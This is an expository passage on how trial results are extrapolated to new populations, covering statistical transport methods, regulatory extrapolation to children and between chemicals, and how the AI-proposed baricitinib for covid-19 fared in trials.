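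Overlap matters only for characteristics that change the treatment's effect. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the condition this way in a framework endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology. A trial without left-handed people can still inform their treatment, unless being left-handed affects how well the treatment works.

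### Overlap in the Senegal malaria study

Mass drug administration means giving everyone in an area a full course of malaria medicine, whether or not they are infected. A trial in 60 villages in south-eastern Senegal compared it with the usual programme, which gives preventive drugs only to children up to age ten. During that year's malaria season, cases fell by 55% more in the villages where everyone was treated (95% confidence interval 28% to 71%).

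*Mapping the local effectiveness of mass drug administration for malaria* (Roh, Tong and colleagues, 2026) estimated what the same treatment would do elsewhere in Senegal, which has 433 communes, its smallest planning areas. The researchers excluded 247 communes because the children's programme was not the standard of care there, so the trial had made the wrong comparison for them. They excluded another 57 for being more densely populated than the trial site. Of the remaining 129, 13 looked too different from the trial area in rainfall, temperature, vegetation and the share of young children, which left 116 communes (27% of the total) with an estimate for the year of treatment.

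Those estimates ranged from a 65% fall in cases to a 23% rise. The fall was statistically significant in 74 communes, and was at least 36% in each. The estimates were generally more precise in the south-east, where conditions were most like those in the trial. Quoting 55% for the whole country would mean applying it to 317 communes for which the trial supports no estimate.

The overlap depended partly on which variables the researchers kept. They considered others that might change the effect, including travel time to a health facility and the predicted level of malaria, but dropped them because they overlapped poorly with the trial sites, varied too little or duplicated other variables. Dropping a variable that overlaps poorly makes the match look better, but if that variable modifies the effect, it becomes an unmeasured difference. Roh and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed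 some modifiers. They had no data on the capacity of local health services, and they assumed that other communes would have malaria control as good as the trial's, where new bed nets had already reached about 98% coverage.

In a check, the model predicted an effect of 50% for the area around the trial villages, close to the trial's 55%. This shows that the calculation works where conditions are nearly the same, but it is little evidence about whether an unmeasured difference would spoil the estimate for a distant commune.

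### How strong an unmeasured modifier would have to be

*Sensitivity analysis* means recalculating a result under different assumptions about what is missing. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, give a simple formula for it:

target effect = reweighted estimate + (strength × imbalance)

*Strength* is how much the treatment's effect changes when the unmeasured modifier rises by one unit. *Imbalance* is the modifier's average in the target minus its average in the trial, among people with the same measured characteristics. If either is zero, the reweighted estimate is correct.

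In the example above, the reweighted benefit was 11 points. Suppose the treatment is a daily pill, and it helps 10 more people in every 100 when patients have someone at home to remind them. Nobody recorded who had such help, but 70% of the trial's participants did, and only 30% of similar people in the target do. The imbalance is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the true benefit in the target is 11 + 10 × (−0.4) = 7 points. With the same imbalance, help at home would have to add 27.5 points to the treatment's benefit to reduce the average benefit in the target to zero, and more than that to make the treatment harmful on average. A doctor could reasonably judge such a large effect implausible.

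Usually nobody knows the strength or the imbalance, or even what the modifier is. Researchers can still set limits on the strength and the imbalance and report *bounds*, the lowest and highest effects that those limits allow. If the strength is at most 10 points and the imbalance at most 0.4, in either direction, an estimated benefit of 11 points could be off by up to 4 points, so the true benefit lies between 7 and 15 points. The single estimate of 11 looks more precise only because it rests on the assumption that strength times imbalance is exactly zero.

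Enrolling more people of the same kind in a trial narrows its confidence interval, which describes chance error, but would not narrow these bounds. Asiaee and colleagues suggest adding the two kinds of uncertainty, so a confidence interval of 6 to 16 points would become 2 to 20.

The bounds are reliable only if the limits used to calculate them are sensible. In one of the paper's simulations, the bounds never contained the true effect when the limit on strength was too low, and always did when it was high enough. To choose sensible limits, researchers can leave out a characteristic they measured, such as age, and see how much error that causes. If an unmeasured modifier would have to be twice as important as age to reverse the conclusion, the conclusion is fairly secure, provided that age is an important modifier. The formula also assumes that the effect changes in a straight line as the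 modifier increases.

*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* describes a method that researchers can use without imagining a particular modifier. They choose one number, which limits how many times more or less common any outcome can be in the target than among similar trial participants on the same treatment. Setting it to 1 gives the usual single estimate, and anything higher gives bounds. The method also allows for differences that are not modifiers in the ordinary sense, such as a clinic delivering a different version of the treatment.

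For example, suppose that after reweighting, 60% of treated people and 49% of untreated people recover. With a limit of 1.1, recovery in the target could be anywhere from 56% to 64% with treatment and from 45% to 54% without it, so the benefit could be anywhere from 2 to 19 percentage points. The bounds on the benefit first include zero at a limit of about 1.13, the paper's "tipping point". These bounds are wide because the lower one is the benefit if treated people in the target do as badly as possible while untreated people do as well as possible.

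### Whether measured differences predict unmeasured ones

Worst cases like that are rare, so it would help to know how large unmeasured differences usually are. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) studied this in *Beyond Reweighting*, using two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social-science experiments. The data covered 680 studies at 65 sites, testing 25 hypotheses. For pairs of sites, the researchers treated one as the source and the other as the target, predicted a range for the target's result, and checked whether the actual result fell inside it.

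Even after reweighting by characteristics such as age, gender, education, income and political views, the actual results fell outside the predicted ranges too often, so measured differences between people did not explain all the differences between sites. The researchers also cite a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which such characteristics explained less than 10% of the discrepancies.

But the size of the measured differences was still a rough guide to the size of the unmeasured ones. Jin and colleagues put both kinds of difference on a common standardised scale and found that the unmeasured difference was often no larger than the measured one. Ranges that allowed for an unmeasured difference up to the size of the measured one contained the actual results about as often as they should, and were much narrower than worst-case bounds.

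Jin and colleagues limit this finding to situations like the ones they studied, where every laboratory tried to run the same experiment and the sites differed in many small, accidental ways. They say it may not hold if one study recruits university students and another recruits only middle-aged people. Many medical extrapolations involve this kind of deliberate difference in who was recruited. The statin trials, for example, excluded people with advanced kidney disease.

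### ACTG 175 and early-stage HIV patients

Yang and colleagues nevertheless used the finding as a rough guide to ACTG 175, a 1990s HIV trial that compared four drug treatments, including zidovudine alone and zidovudine with didanosine. Adding didanosine raised the share of patients alive without disease progression after two years by 13 percentage points.

Lee, Ghosh and Yang (2022), in *Transporting survival of an HIV clinical trial to the external target populations*, applied this comparison to American patients at an earlier stage of infection. These patients differed from the trial participants most in their CD4 count, a measure of the immune cells that HIV destroys. It averaged 351 in the trial and 546 in the early-stage patients. Adjusting for the measured differences reduced the gain from 13 points to 10.

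Overlap was thin at high CD4 counts. About half of the early-stage patients had a count above 500, compared with 11% of the trial participants (roughly 110 people). The estimate for the healthier half of the target therefore depends mainly on those few participants and on the model. *Transporting Trial Evidence Under Posterior Drift and Possible Hidden Confounding* (2026) was more cautious when it applied the same trial to a group of American women with HIV. It used only the trial's 367 women and left out women in the target whose counts were above the highest in the trial. This improves the match but gives no estimate for the women left out.

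Lee and colleagues described the assumption of no missing important modifiers as plausible but impossible to verify. Yang and colleagues later used the measured differences as a benchmark. Those differences had moved the estimate by 3 points, so an unmeasured modifier of similar strength would put the true gain between about 7 and 13 points.

That range is reasonable as an illustration, but it relies on an extrapolation. Jin and colleagues studied social-science experiments that were meant to be identical, whereas ACTG 175 selected patients by CD4 count and the target patients were at a different stage of disease. Jin and colleagues' finding applies to standardised differences, but the 3 points are not standardised. The range also leaves out chance error. Yang and colleagues classify the whole analysis as exploratory because the researchers did it after the trial and had not fixed the assumptions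 in advance.

### Predicting a risk that is already known

Sometimes nobody in the target has received the new treatment, but records show how people there fare without it. Researchers can then run a *falsification check*, in which they use the trial's untreated group to predict the risk for untreated people in the target and compare that prediction with the records. If the prediction is badly wrong, at least one of their assumptions is false.

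Robertson, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this for lung cancer screening in *Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures*. The source was an American trial that offered current and former heavy smokers either CT scans or chest X-rays. The target was 951 people in a national survey who would have qualified for the trial but had no CT screening because it was not yet readily available. The researchers treated X-rays and no screening as equivalent because an earlier trial had found that chest X-rays did not reduce deaths.

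| Method | Died within six years without CT screening | Died within six years with CT screening | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial result as it stands | 6.8% | 6.3% | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Trial's risks, adjusted to the target | 8.7% | 8.0% | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Trial's ratio, applied to the target's own risk | 15.0% | 13.7% | 1.23 | 0.92 |

In the survey, 15.0% of people died within six years. The adjusted trial data predicted 8.7%, so the check failed clearly. Adjusting for age, smoking, illnesses and other characteristics closed less than a quarter of the gap between the trial and the survey. The trial's volunteers were probably healthier in ways nobody had recorded.

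The ratio may still carry over. Researchers usually have to account for far fewer differences between the populations to borrow a ratio than to predict a risk of death correctly, because only the differences that change the ratio matter, not everything that affects survival. Applying the trial's ratio of 0.92 to the survey's higher risk gives a benefit of about 1.2 deaths prevented per 100 people, more than twice the trial's figure.

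Robertson and colleagues consider that figure more believable, but the check did not test it. The last row matches the survey's 15.0% because the method takes that number from the survey. Nobody in the survey had CT screening, so it provides no evidence that the ratio in the target is 0.92. A failed check is therefore good evidence against borrowing absolute risks, but passing one would not prove that the treatment works equally well in the target. Ratios can change too, as they did for statins in dialysis patients.

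### Two trials of 17-OHPC

The strongest test is to compare the effect transported from one trial to a target population with the result of a second trial in that population. This test was possible for 17-OHPC, a synthetic form of the hormone progesterone. Doctors injected it weekly into pregnant women who had already had a spontaneous preterm birth, to try to prevent another.

In 2003 Meis and colleagues reported a trial of 463 American women in which 36.3% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% on placebo. The investigators had stopped the trial early because of the benefit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug on condition that a second trial confirmed the result. That trial, PROLONG, used the same protocol in 1,708 women in nine countries, mainly in eastern Europe. In PROLONG, 23.1% of women on the drug gave birth early, 1.2 points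 more than the 21.9% on placebo (interval from 3.0 points fewer to 5.3 points more). The FDA withdrew its approval in 2023.

The leading explanation was that the drug works only in women at high risk. The women in the first trial were more likely to smoke and to have had several preterm births, and 59% of them were Black, compared with 7% in PROLONG. But a lower baseline risk is not enough to explain the result. If the first trial's risk ratio of 0.66 had held in PROLONG, the drug would have prevented about 7 preterm births per 100 women, and PROLONG's confidence interval excludes a reduction of more than 3 per 100. The risk ratio must have differed between the two groups of women, or one of the trials must have been misleading.

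Virkud, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2025), in *Clarifying contradictions*, tested whether the recorded differences between the women in the two trials could explain the conflict. They adjusted each trial's results to estimate the effect in the other trial's population. If those differences explained the conflict, the first trial's benefit should have disappeared after adjustment to PROLONG's population, and PROLONG should have shown a benefit after adjustment to the first trial's.

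Neither happened. The first trial still showed 18.6 fewer preterm births per 100 after its results were adjusted to match the women in PROLONG, and PROLONG showed 5.2 more when adjusted to match the women in the first trial. The results were similar when the analysis used only PROLONG's American participants, which should have removed some unmeasured differences between countries.

Virkud and colleagues conclude that the measured characteristics do not explain the conflict. The estimates support that conclusion but are too imprecise to establish it. The interval for the first trial's transported effect runs from 55.9 fewer preterm births per 100 to 8.8 more, so it includes PROLONG's result. In both directions, chance could account for the gap between the transported effect and the observed one.

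The analysis also can't show what caused the conflict. It may have been an unmeasured modifier, such as access to good care, or the first trial may have been wrong about its own participants. By chance, 41% of its placebo group had had more than one preterm birth, compared with 28% of the women on the drug. Adjusting for this and other recorded differences changed the result only slightly, but the groups may also have differed in ways that weren't recorded. For example, nobody had measured the length of the women's cervix, and a short one can triple the risk. If short cervixes were 1.5 times as common in the placebo group, the risk ratio would be about 0.84, with an interval that includes no effect. Reweighting can't correct this kind of error, which carries over to the target along with the result.

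### How often researchers make the comparison

Comparisons with an observed result are uncommon. *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?* (Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues, 2025) found 64 studies published from 2010 to December 2024 that had transported an effect from one population to another. The main purpose of 44 was to develop a method. Only 20 set out to answer a practical question, and only seven of those discussed overlap.

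Eleven of the 20 studies had at least some data on treatment and outcomes in the target, and six of those compared the transported effect with the one observed there. The other nine had no such data, usually because nobody had studied the treatment in the target, which was why the effect was transported. The review did not assess the quality of the studies or calculate how often transported effects were right, so there is no general success rate to apply to a new case.

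## How regulators license extrapolation to children and between chemicals

Regulators often have to accept or refuse an extrapolation before anyone can compare it with results from the target. For example, a company may want to sell an adult medicine for children, or to register one chemical using toxicity tests on another. The company has to justify the extrapolation in writing, and regulators can demand more evidence.

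### From adults to children

Repeating every adult trial in children would expose many of them to placebos and useless drugs, and some childhood diseases are too rare for a large trial. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024) describes how companies can instead extrapolate from evidence in another population. ICH is a council through which regulators in many countries agree on common rules. The source population, from which the evidence comes, is usually adults, but it can be other children, such as adolescents when the target population is younger.

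The company first writes an *extrapolation concept*, which compares the source and target on three points. One is the disease, including its causes and usual course. For example, many causes of heart failure differ between adults and children, but one cause, dilated cardiomyopathy (a stretched and weakened heart muscle), is similar in both, so a company could limit the extrapolation to children with that condition.

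Extrapolation to children also depends on how the drug acts. Children may absorb or clear a drug at a different rate from adults, and its target may not have developed yet. If a receptor does not exist in the first six months of life, a drug that acts only on that receptor cannot work before then.

The last point is the response to treatment, for which the company can also use evidence on related drugs. Adult and child trials often measure different outcomes. A trial in adults may measure how far patients walk in six minutes, which is impossible for babies. The company then needs a *bridging biomarker*, a measurement that correlates with real benefit in both groups.

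Regulators used to class extrapolation as full, partial or none. The guideline drops these classes because similarity is a matter of degree. The company lists what it still doesn't know and writes an *extrapolation plan* with studies to address those gaps. If the evidence of similarity is strong, the company may only need to find the dose that gives children the blood levels that work in adults, which is called *exposure matching*. If the evidence is weaker, the company may also have to measure a biomarker or run a trial without a control group. If serious doubt remains, it needs a randomised trial, though usually a smaller one than it would need without adult data.

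Regulators were long reluctant to extrapolate safety at all. Their reluctance is compatible with the advice that GRADE raters should expect harms to carry over better than benefits. A harm seen in adults will probably occur in children too, but children may also suffer harms that adults can't. For example, steroids slow growth in children whose bones are still lengthening, which no adult trial could have shown. Companies may now use adult safety data to decide how much more to collect, but they still have to look for harms specific to the child's age.

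### Focal epilepsy drugs

Focal seizures, also called partial onset seizures, start in one part of the brain. The FDA used to require at least one controlled trial in children before approving a drug for children with these seizures. Those trials eventually gave the FDA enough data to check whether results in adults predicted results in children.

According to ACCP's *FDA Conducts Analysis to Assess Acceptability of Extrapolation*, the FDA worked with the University of Maryland and a consortium of academic epilepsy researchers to compare how much seizures decreased at each level of drug in the blood, using trials of drugs already approved for both adults and children. The relationship was similar in adults and in children aged four and over.

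The FDA's draft *Drugs for Treatment of Partial Onset Seizures* (2018) therefore proposed accepting adult results for children from age four. The final version (2019) lowered the age to two, and the revised version (2024) lowered it to one month. Eslicarbazepine was one drug approved this way, according to HCPLive's *FDA Expands APTIOM Indication Through Extrapolation for Partial-Onset Seizures*.

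This approach partly avoids the extrapolator's circle because the FDA learned from older drugs how results in adults relate to results in children, and it applies that to new drugs. It still has to assume that a new drug will behave like the older ones, but this is easier to accept because the older drugs appeared to work in several different ways.

The evidence is weaker for babies than for older children, because the comparison of blood levels and seizures covered only children aged four and over. For younger children, the FDA relied mainly on its judgement that focal seizures are easy to recognise from one month of age and closely resemble those in older patients. Some trials had also enrolled babies as young as one month and found a similar response.

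The FDA's conclusion has limits that an AI summary could easily omit. It does not cover other types of seizure, and when the FDA judged the disease similar in adults and children, it excluded children whose focal seizures are part of a severe epilepsy such as Lennox–Gastaut syndrome. Companies must still measure drug levels in the blood of patients from one month to 16 years old and choose doses that produce the same levels as in adults. They must then study safety, generally in at least 100 children treated for six months or more.

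### Antidepressants

Adult results carried over much less well for depression. *Comparative efficacy and tolerability of antidepressants for major depressive disorder in children and adolescents* (Cipriani and colleagues, 2016) combined 34 trials of 14 drugs and found that only fluoxetine was clearly better than a placebo. *New generation antidepressants for depression in children and adolescents* (Hetrick and colleagues, 2021) found that most newer drugs probably reduce symptoms, but by too little to matter much to patients.

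The failure may be only partial. Young people in these trials often improve a good deal on placebo, which makes it harder for any drug to show a benefit. The drugs may therefore work better in children than the trials suggest, but adult results can't establish that.

The trials in young people also revealed a risk that a company with data only on older adults would have missed. In 2004 the FDA combined 24 antidepressant trials with more than 4,400 children and adolescents and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of those on a drug and 2% of those on placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. The FDA later found no such increase in adults over 24.

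### How often the FDA has extrapolated

*Extrapolation of Adult Data and Other Data in Pediatric Drug-Development Programs* (Dunne et al., 2011) reviewed 166 medicines that companies had studied in children at the FDA's request between 1998 and 2008. The FDA had extrapolated effectiveness from adults to some degree for 82.5% of the medicines. It extrapolated fully for 14.5%, and for 68% it also wanted some evidence of effectiveness in children.

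Companies gained a new approved use in children for 61% of the medicines for which the FDA extrapolated from adults and 34% of those for which it didn't. This doesn't show that the extrapolations were correct, because the FDA extrapolated when it already expected children to respond like adults, and extrapolation reduced the evidence a company needed.

### Combining adult and child data with a mixture prior

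When a company does run a trial in children, it can combine the result with the adult data. Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*, found 218 methods for borrowing results between populations, 184 of them Bayesian. A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, which describes how plausible each possible effect is before the trial, and updates it with the trial's data.

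Suppose a drug improves a symptom score by 5 points in adults, with a standard error of 1 (the typical size of the chance error). In a small children's trial it improves the score by only 1 point, with a standard error of 2. These figures are invented. The simplest way to combine them is full pooling, which weights each result by one divided by its squared standard error. The adult result gets a weight of 1 and the children's result a weight of 0.25:

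(1 × 5 + 0.25 × 1) ÷ 1.25 = 4.2

Full pooling gives the adult data four times as much weight as the children's, although the question is about children. It also assumes the true effect is the same in both groups, which is what the company is trying to find out.

A *mixture prior* allows for the possibility that it isn't. Half of the prior follows the adult result, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The other half is deliberately vague, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, so it allows almost any effect. The calculation has three steps:

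1. Work out how strongly each half predicted the children's result. Allowing for chance error in the trial, the adult half predicts results around 5 with a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or 2.2, and the vague half predicts results around 0 with a standard deviation of √(10² + 2²), or 10.2. The probability density at the observed result of 1 is 0.036 for the adult half and 0.039 for the vague half.
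2. Update the weights. Both halves started at 50%, so the adult half now gets 0.036 ÷ (0.036 + 0.039), or 48%, and the vague half gets 52%.
3. Combine the two answers. The adult half gives 4.2, as in full pooling. The vague half gives 0.96, close to the children's own result. The final estimate is 0.48 × 4.2 + 0.52 × 0.96, or about 2.5.

The table shows what happens with other results from a children's trial of the same size.

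| Result in children | Final weight on the adult half | Estimate with the mixture prior | Estimate with full pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 48% | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| −3 | Under 1% | −2.8 | 3.4 |

Conflict reduces borrowing because the adult half predicts a narrow range of results. It gains weight when the children's result is close to 5 and loses weight quickly as the result moves away. The vague half spreads its prediction thinly over a wide range, so it gets most of the weight when the result is far from 5. Full pooling can't adjust in this way, and it still gives a benefit of 3.4 points when the children in the trial got worse.

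The estimate of 2.5 is an average of two quite different answers, and its standard deviation is 2.2. This is slightly larger than the standard deviation from the children's trial alone, so borrowing has not made the estimate more precise. Full pooling would have given a misleadingly small standard deviation of 0.9.

A mixture prior can also borrow too much. If the children's trial had been a quarter of the size, with a standard error of 4, the same result of 1 would have left 62% of the weight on the adult half, because a small trial provides only weak evidence against the adult data. With four times as many children, the weight would have been 12%.

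The estimate also depends on the choice of vague prior. Raising its standard deviation from 10 to 100 spreads the vague half so thinly that the adult half ends up with 90% of the weight and the estimate rises to 3.9, even though the wider prior looks more cautious. A company could therefore choose a prior that gives it a better result. Under EMA's guideline, companies should fix the method in advance, show how it performs when the adults' and children's data conflict, and always report an analysis of the children's data alone.

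### From one chemical to another

European law requires companies to submit safety data on the chemicals they make or import. To avoid testing every substance on animals, a company can use *read-across*, which means predicting a property of one substance from tests on similar ones. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) describes how its experts judge these predictions in its *Read-Across Assessment Framework (RAAF)* (2017).

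The two substances must have similar structures, and the company must also give a hypothesis that explains why the structures allow the prediction and why their differences don't make it unreliable. The hypothesis is usually either that both substances turn into the same compound in the body, which causes the effect, or that the body is exposed to different compounds that act in the same way. The Nordic Council of Ministers used the second kind of hypothesis to assess a case about isobutylparaben, a preservative, and sperm quality in rats exposed around birth.

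The company has to make a separate case for each property, because two chemicals may irritate the skin equally even though only one harms fertility.

The agency's experts divide each case into key scientific questions, such as whether the company has properly described the source substance and its impurities. They score each answer from 5 to 1. According to an ECHA presentation, scores of 5, 4 and 3 mean the answer is acceptable with high, medium or just sufficient confidence. A 2 means the answer needs more information, and a 1 means it is unacceptable.

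Some cases fail before scoring starts because the company has not identified its substance clearly or has documented its reasoning too poorly to assess. ECHA's experts judge what the company submitted and don't do extra research to repair a weak case. A chatbot user who fills the gaps in an answer with charitable guesses is being more lenient than those experts.

### What must be shown beyond structure

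*Guidance on the use of read-across for chemical safety assessment* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for the European Food Safety Authority. Assessors first define the question and decide how much uncertainty they can tolerate. They then describe the target substance, search for similar substances, evaluate them, make the prediction and assess its uncertainty. Setting the tolerance first makes it harder for assessors to relax it later to accept a convenient answer.

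The evaluation covers how the body absorbs, changes and removes each substance, and how each causes harm. Assessors rate uncertainty as high, moderate or low for each of 17 items, including the quality of the toxicity data and of the databases searched. No formula combines the ratings, so experts judge the overall uncertainty. If it is too high, the company can supply more evidence. If it is still too high after that, the company may have to test the target substance directly.

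One of the authority's examples shows why similar structure alone is a poor guide. Researchers wanted to know whether 2-methylhexanoic acid harms unborn animals, and found seven similar acids that others had already tested. Four, including the epilepsy drug valproic acid, caused brain or spinal cord defects in embryos, and three did not. Someone who relied on just one of these acids could have reached either conclusion, depending on which they chose. The researchers tested the acids in the laboratory, including on zebrafish embryos and mouse stem cells, and concluded that 2-methylhexanoic acid might not be entirely safe.

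A prediction of safety needs stronger support than a prediction of harm, because wrongly predicting safety is more dangerous. Close resemblance to several well-tested harmless substances is good evidence that a substance is safe. Bennekou and colleagues distinguish this from the weaker argument that the substance doesn't resemble any known poison, which is no reason to stop worrying because it's possible that nobody has tested anything like it. An AI system that reports finding no evidence of harm may be making the weaker argument.

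Read-across works better for some properties than for others. In one check on about 2,000 chemicals, it correctly predicted the result of the Ames test, which detects mutations in bacteria, 85% of the time. That figure covers only chemicals that met fixed limits for similarity in structure, molecular weight and fat solubility. It is hard to interpret without knowing how many chemicals tested positive, because always guessing the more common result can also score well. Predictions of whether a chemical breaks or rearranges chromosomes were unsatisfactory, probably because there were fewer data and they were of lower quality. The assessors therefore use read-across alongside other evidence and don't normally treat it as proof that a substance is safe.

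### Rotenone and deguelin

Rotenone, a pesticide, is associated with Parkinson's disease in exposed workers, and researchers use it to produce Parkinson's-like symptoms in animals. Deguelin, a closely related substance, can also cause these symptoms in rats, but its effect on people is unclear. Bennekou and colleagues describe a case study in which researchers used rotenone as the source chemical and deguelin as the target.

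They began with the testable hypothesis that deguelin causes the same chain of events as rotenone but with a different strength. Rotenone blocks complex I, a part of the cell's energy supply. This damages the nerve cells that control movement, which leads to the symptoms.

In computer models, both substances bound to complex I in the same way. In laboratory tests, both substances blocked complex I and disrupted the cells' energy supply, but rotenone was about three times as potent and did more damage to the fine branches of nerve cells. Evidence also showed that the body handles the two substances similarly, which mattered because a poison that never reached the brain would be less of a concern.

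The researchers concluded that deguelin acts like rotenone but more weakly. This warning is well supported because they checked several stages of the mechanism in deguelin itself. Their work doesn't show that deguelin has caused Parkinson's disease in anyone, or how much exposure would be dangerous. The evidence for the last link, from damaged nerve cells to human disease, still comes mainly from rotenone.

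### Asking an AI system for the same things

No regulator would accept a submission whose only argument was that a treatment works in adults and so should work in children. AI answers based on evidence from another domain often contain little more than this kind of argument. They usually leave out an explicit hypothesis that the two domains are similar, the evidence for it and a plan to confirm it, but a user can ask for all three.

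Suppose the parents of a five-month-old with infantile spasms ask a chatbot about a drug for focal seizures in adults. It replies that the FDA accepts adult results for patients as young as one month. The parents ask what would have to be true for those results to apply to their son. It answers that his spasms would need to have similar causes to focal seizures in adults and respond to similar blood levels of the drug. The FDA concluded that children and adults were similar in these ways only for focal seizures, so the parents can see that the adult results may not apply to their son. When they ask for evidence about spasms, the chatbot has to find trials in babies with spasms or say that it has none.

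If the baby had focal seizures instead, the hypothesis would have good support, and the parents could then ask how they and his doctor would find out whether the drug was working. Before treatment starts, they should agree with the doctor on when to measure the drug's blood level, how to count seizures, which side effects to watch for and what result would be a reason to stop. They should also agree on how long an improvement has to last before they credit the drug, because seizures can become less frequent for a while without treatment.

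## How AI extrapolations have fared when tested

Researchers have now checked some AI extrapolations against what happened in the target domain. They have run trials of drugs that AI proposed for new diseases, tried prediction models on patients in new locations, and compared language models' forecasts of human experiments with the actual results.

### How a knowledge graph led to baricitinib

In February 2020, researchers at the London company BenevolentAI proposed treating covid-19 with baricitinib, a tablet for rheumatoid arthritis. *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* (Smith, Oechsle and colleagues, 2021) describes how they chose the drug. They searched a *knowledge graph*, a network of links between drugs, proteins, diseases and biological processes that software builds from databases and scientific papers.

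The graph contained little about the new virus, so the researchers first added about 40,000 links from recent papers on coronaviruses. They then identified the human proteins most closely linked to the infection and looked at how those proteins clustered. Several clusters involved inflammation. One small cluster involved endocytosis, in which a cell folds its outer membrane around something and takes it in, and they guessed that the virus entered cells this way.

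Next the researchers searched the graph for approved drugs that act on both endocytosis and inflammatory signals, and found 16. Nine bound the endocytosis proteins too weakly to be useful. They chose baricitinib from the other seven mainly because an ordinary dose should put enough of it in the blood to affect both. The search took 48 hours, and people guided it throughout.

The case for baricitinib therefore had two parts. The drug blocks JAK1 and JAK2, enzymes that relay inflammatory signals, so it might calm the immune reaction that damages the lungs in severe covid-19. It also blocks AAK1, a protein involved in endocytosis, so it might keep the virus out of cells. However, JAK enzymes also relay the signals of interferon, one of the body's defences against viruses, so blocking them might instead have helped the virus. Smith and colleagues had reasons to think this effect would be small,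 but they needed trials in patients to find out.

### What the baricitinib trials found

*Baricitinib plus Remdesivir for Hospitalized Adults with Covid-19* (2021) reports the first large trial, ACTT-2. All 1,033 patients received the antiviral drug remdesivir, and half also took baricitinib. Those on baricitinib recovered in a median of 7 days, compared with 8 on placebo (rate ratio for recovery 1.16, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.32). Among patients who needed high-flow oxygen or a ventilator mask, the median was 10 days with the drug and 18 without it. Within 28 days, 5.1% of patients on baricitinib and 7.8% of those on placebo had died, but the hazard ratio of 0.65 was too uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 1.09) for the trial to show that baricitinib saved lives. Smith and colleagues report this result as a 35% reduction in deaths and omit the interval.

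The main outcome in COV-BARRIER, a trial sponsored by the drug's manufacturer, was whether patients needed more breathing support or died. This happened to 27.8% of patients on baricitinib and 30.5% on placebo, a difference that chance could explain. Yet 62 of 764 patients on baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 100 of 761 on placebo, a 38% lower death rate.

The largest trial was RECOVERY, which tested many covid treatments in British hospitals. *Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19* (RECOVERY Collaborative Group, 2022) compared baricitinib plus usual care with usual care alone in 8,156 patients. Within 28 days, 12.4% of patients given baricitinib had died, compared with 13.6% of those given usual care alone. Adjusted for a small difference in age, the rate ratio was 0.87 (confidence interval 0.77 to 0.99). The group then combined this result with eight earlier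 trials of JAK blockers and found that the drugs reduced deaths by about a fifth (rate ratio 0.80, confidence interval 0.72 to 0.89).

The proposal was therefore a real success. BenevolentAI's researchers published it before the trials, and the drug they named reduces deaths.

### Which part of the rationale the trials support

The trials support the anti-inflammatory part much better than the antiviral part. Dexamethasone, a steroid, and tocilizumab, which blocks a single inflammatory signal, also reduce deaths from severe covid-19, and neither works by keeping the virus out of cells.

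Other JAK blockers provide a more direct comparison. Five of the eight earlier trials tested ruxolitinib or tofacitinib. Combining their figures from the RECOVERY paper gives a rate ratio for death of about 0.50 (interval 0.30 to 0.83). Smith and colleagues found that ruxolitinib binds AAK1 more than 200 times less tightly than baricitinib does. The laboratory study *Mechanism of baricitinib supports artificial intelligence‐predicted testing in COVID‐19 patients* found that tofacitinib does not bind AAK1 strongly either. If keeping the virus out were essential, these drugs should have done worse. The comparison is rough, because more than half of the information comes from one trial of ruxolitinib in about 200 patients.

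The timing of the benefit supports the same conclusion. A drug that blocks viral entry should help most early in the illness, but in RECOVERY the rate ratio was 0.90 for patients ill for a week or less and 0.85 for those ill for longer.

Researchers also looked for the antiviral effect itself. The laboratory study confirmed the first link by showing that baricitinib bound AAK1 nearly as tightly as it bound JAK1 and JAK2. The evidence for the later links is weaker. According to the review *Two Years into the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the drug reduced viral replication in miniature livers grown from cells but not in two other cell types. In infected monkeys it reduced lung inflammation without lowering the amount of virus.

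There is little evidence from patients. RECOVERY did not measure virus levels. Trøseid, Arribas and colleagues (2023), in *Efficacy and safety of baricitinib in hospitalized adults*, measured them in a European trial called Bari-SolidAct and found no difference between baricitinib and placebo. They also found no difference in markers of inflammation, although other evidence supports an anti-inflammatory effect. They had stopped the trial after 275 of a planned 1,900 patients because RECOVERY had already shown a benefit, so Bari-SolidAct could easily have missed either effect.

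Smith and colleagues suggest one sign that baricitinib has an antiviral effect. In the ACTT-4 trial, where everyone also took remdesivir, baricitinib did no better than dexamethasone. In COV-BARRIER, where few people took remdesivir, it added to the benefit of steroids. They speculate that remdesivir had made baricitinib's antiviral effect redundant. This is weak evidence because ACTT-4 gave baricitinib instead of a steroid, while COV-BARRIER mostly gave it as well as one. In RECOVERY, baricitinib's benefit did not clearly depend on whether patients were taking remdesivir.

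The antiviral idea was the graph's most original contribution, but little evidence from patients supports it. The anti-inflammatory idea was more familiar, and other researchers were testing related drugs for the same reason. The search was still useful, because requiring both effects reduced a long list of anti-inflammatory drugs to one candidate within two days, and that candidate worked. But its success is poor evidence for the graph's account of how the virus enters cells, and anyone who used that account to choose the next drug would be taking a new risk.

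### Why the effect in RECOVERY was smaller

The eight earlier trials of JAK blockers had suggested a 43% reduction in deaths. A reduction that large would have prevented nearly 6 deaths per 100 patients at the 13.6% death rate under usual care in RECOVERY. The rate ratio found in RECOVERY implies that fewer than 2 deaths per 100 were prevented.

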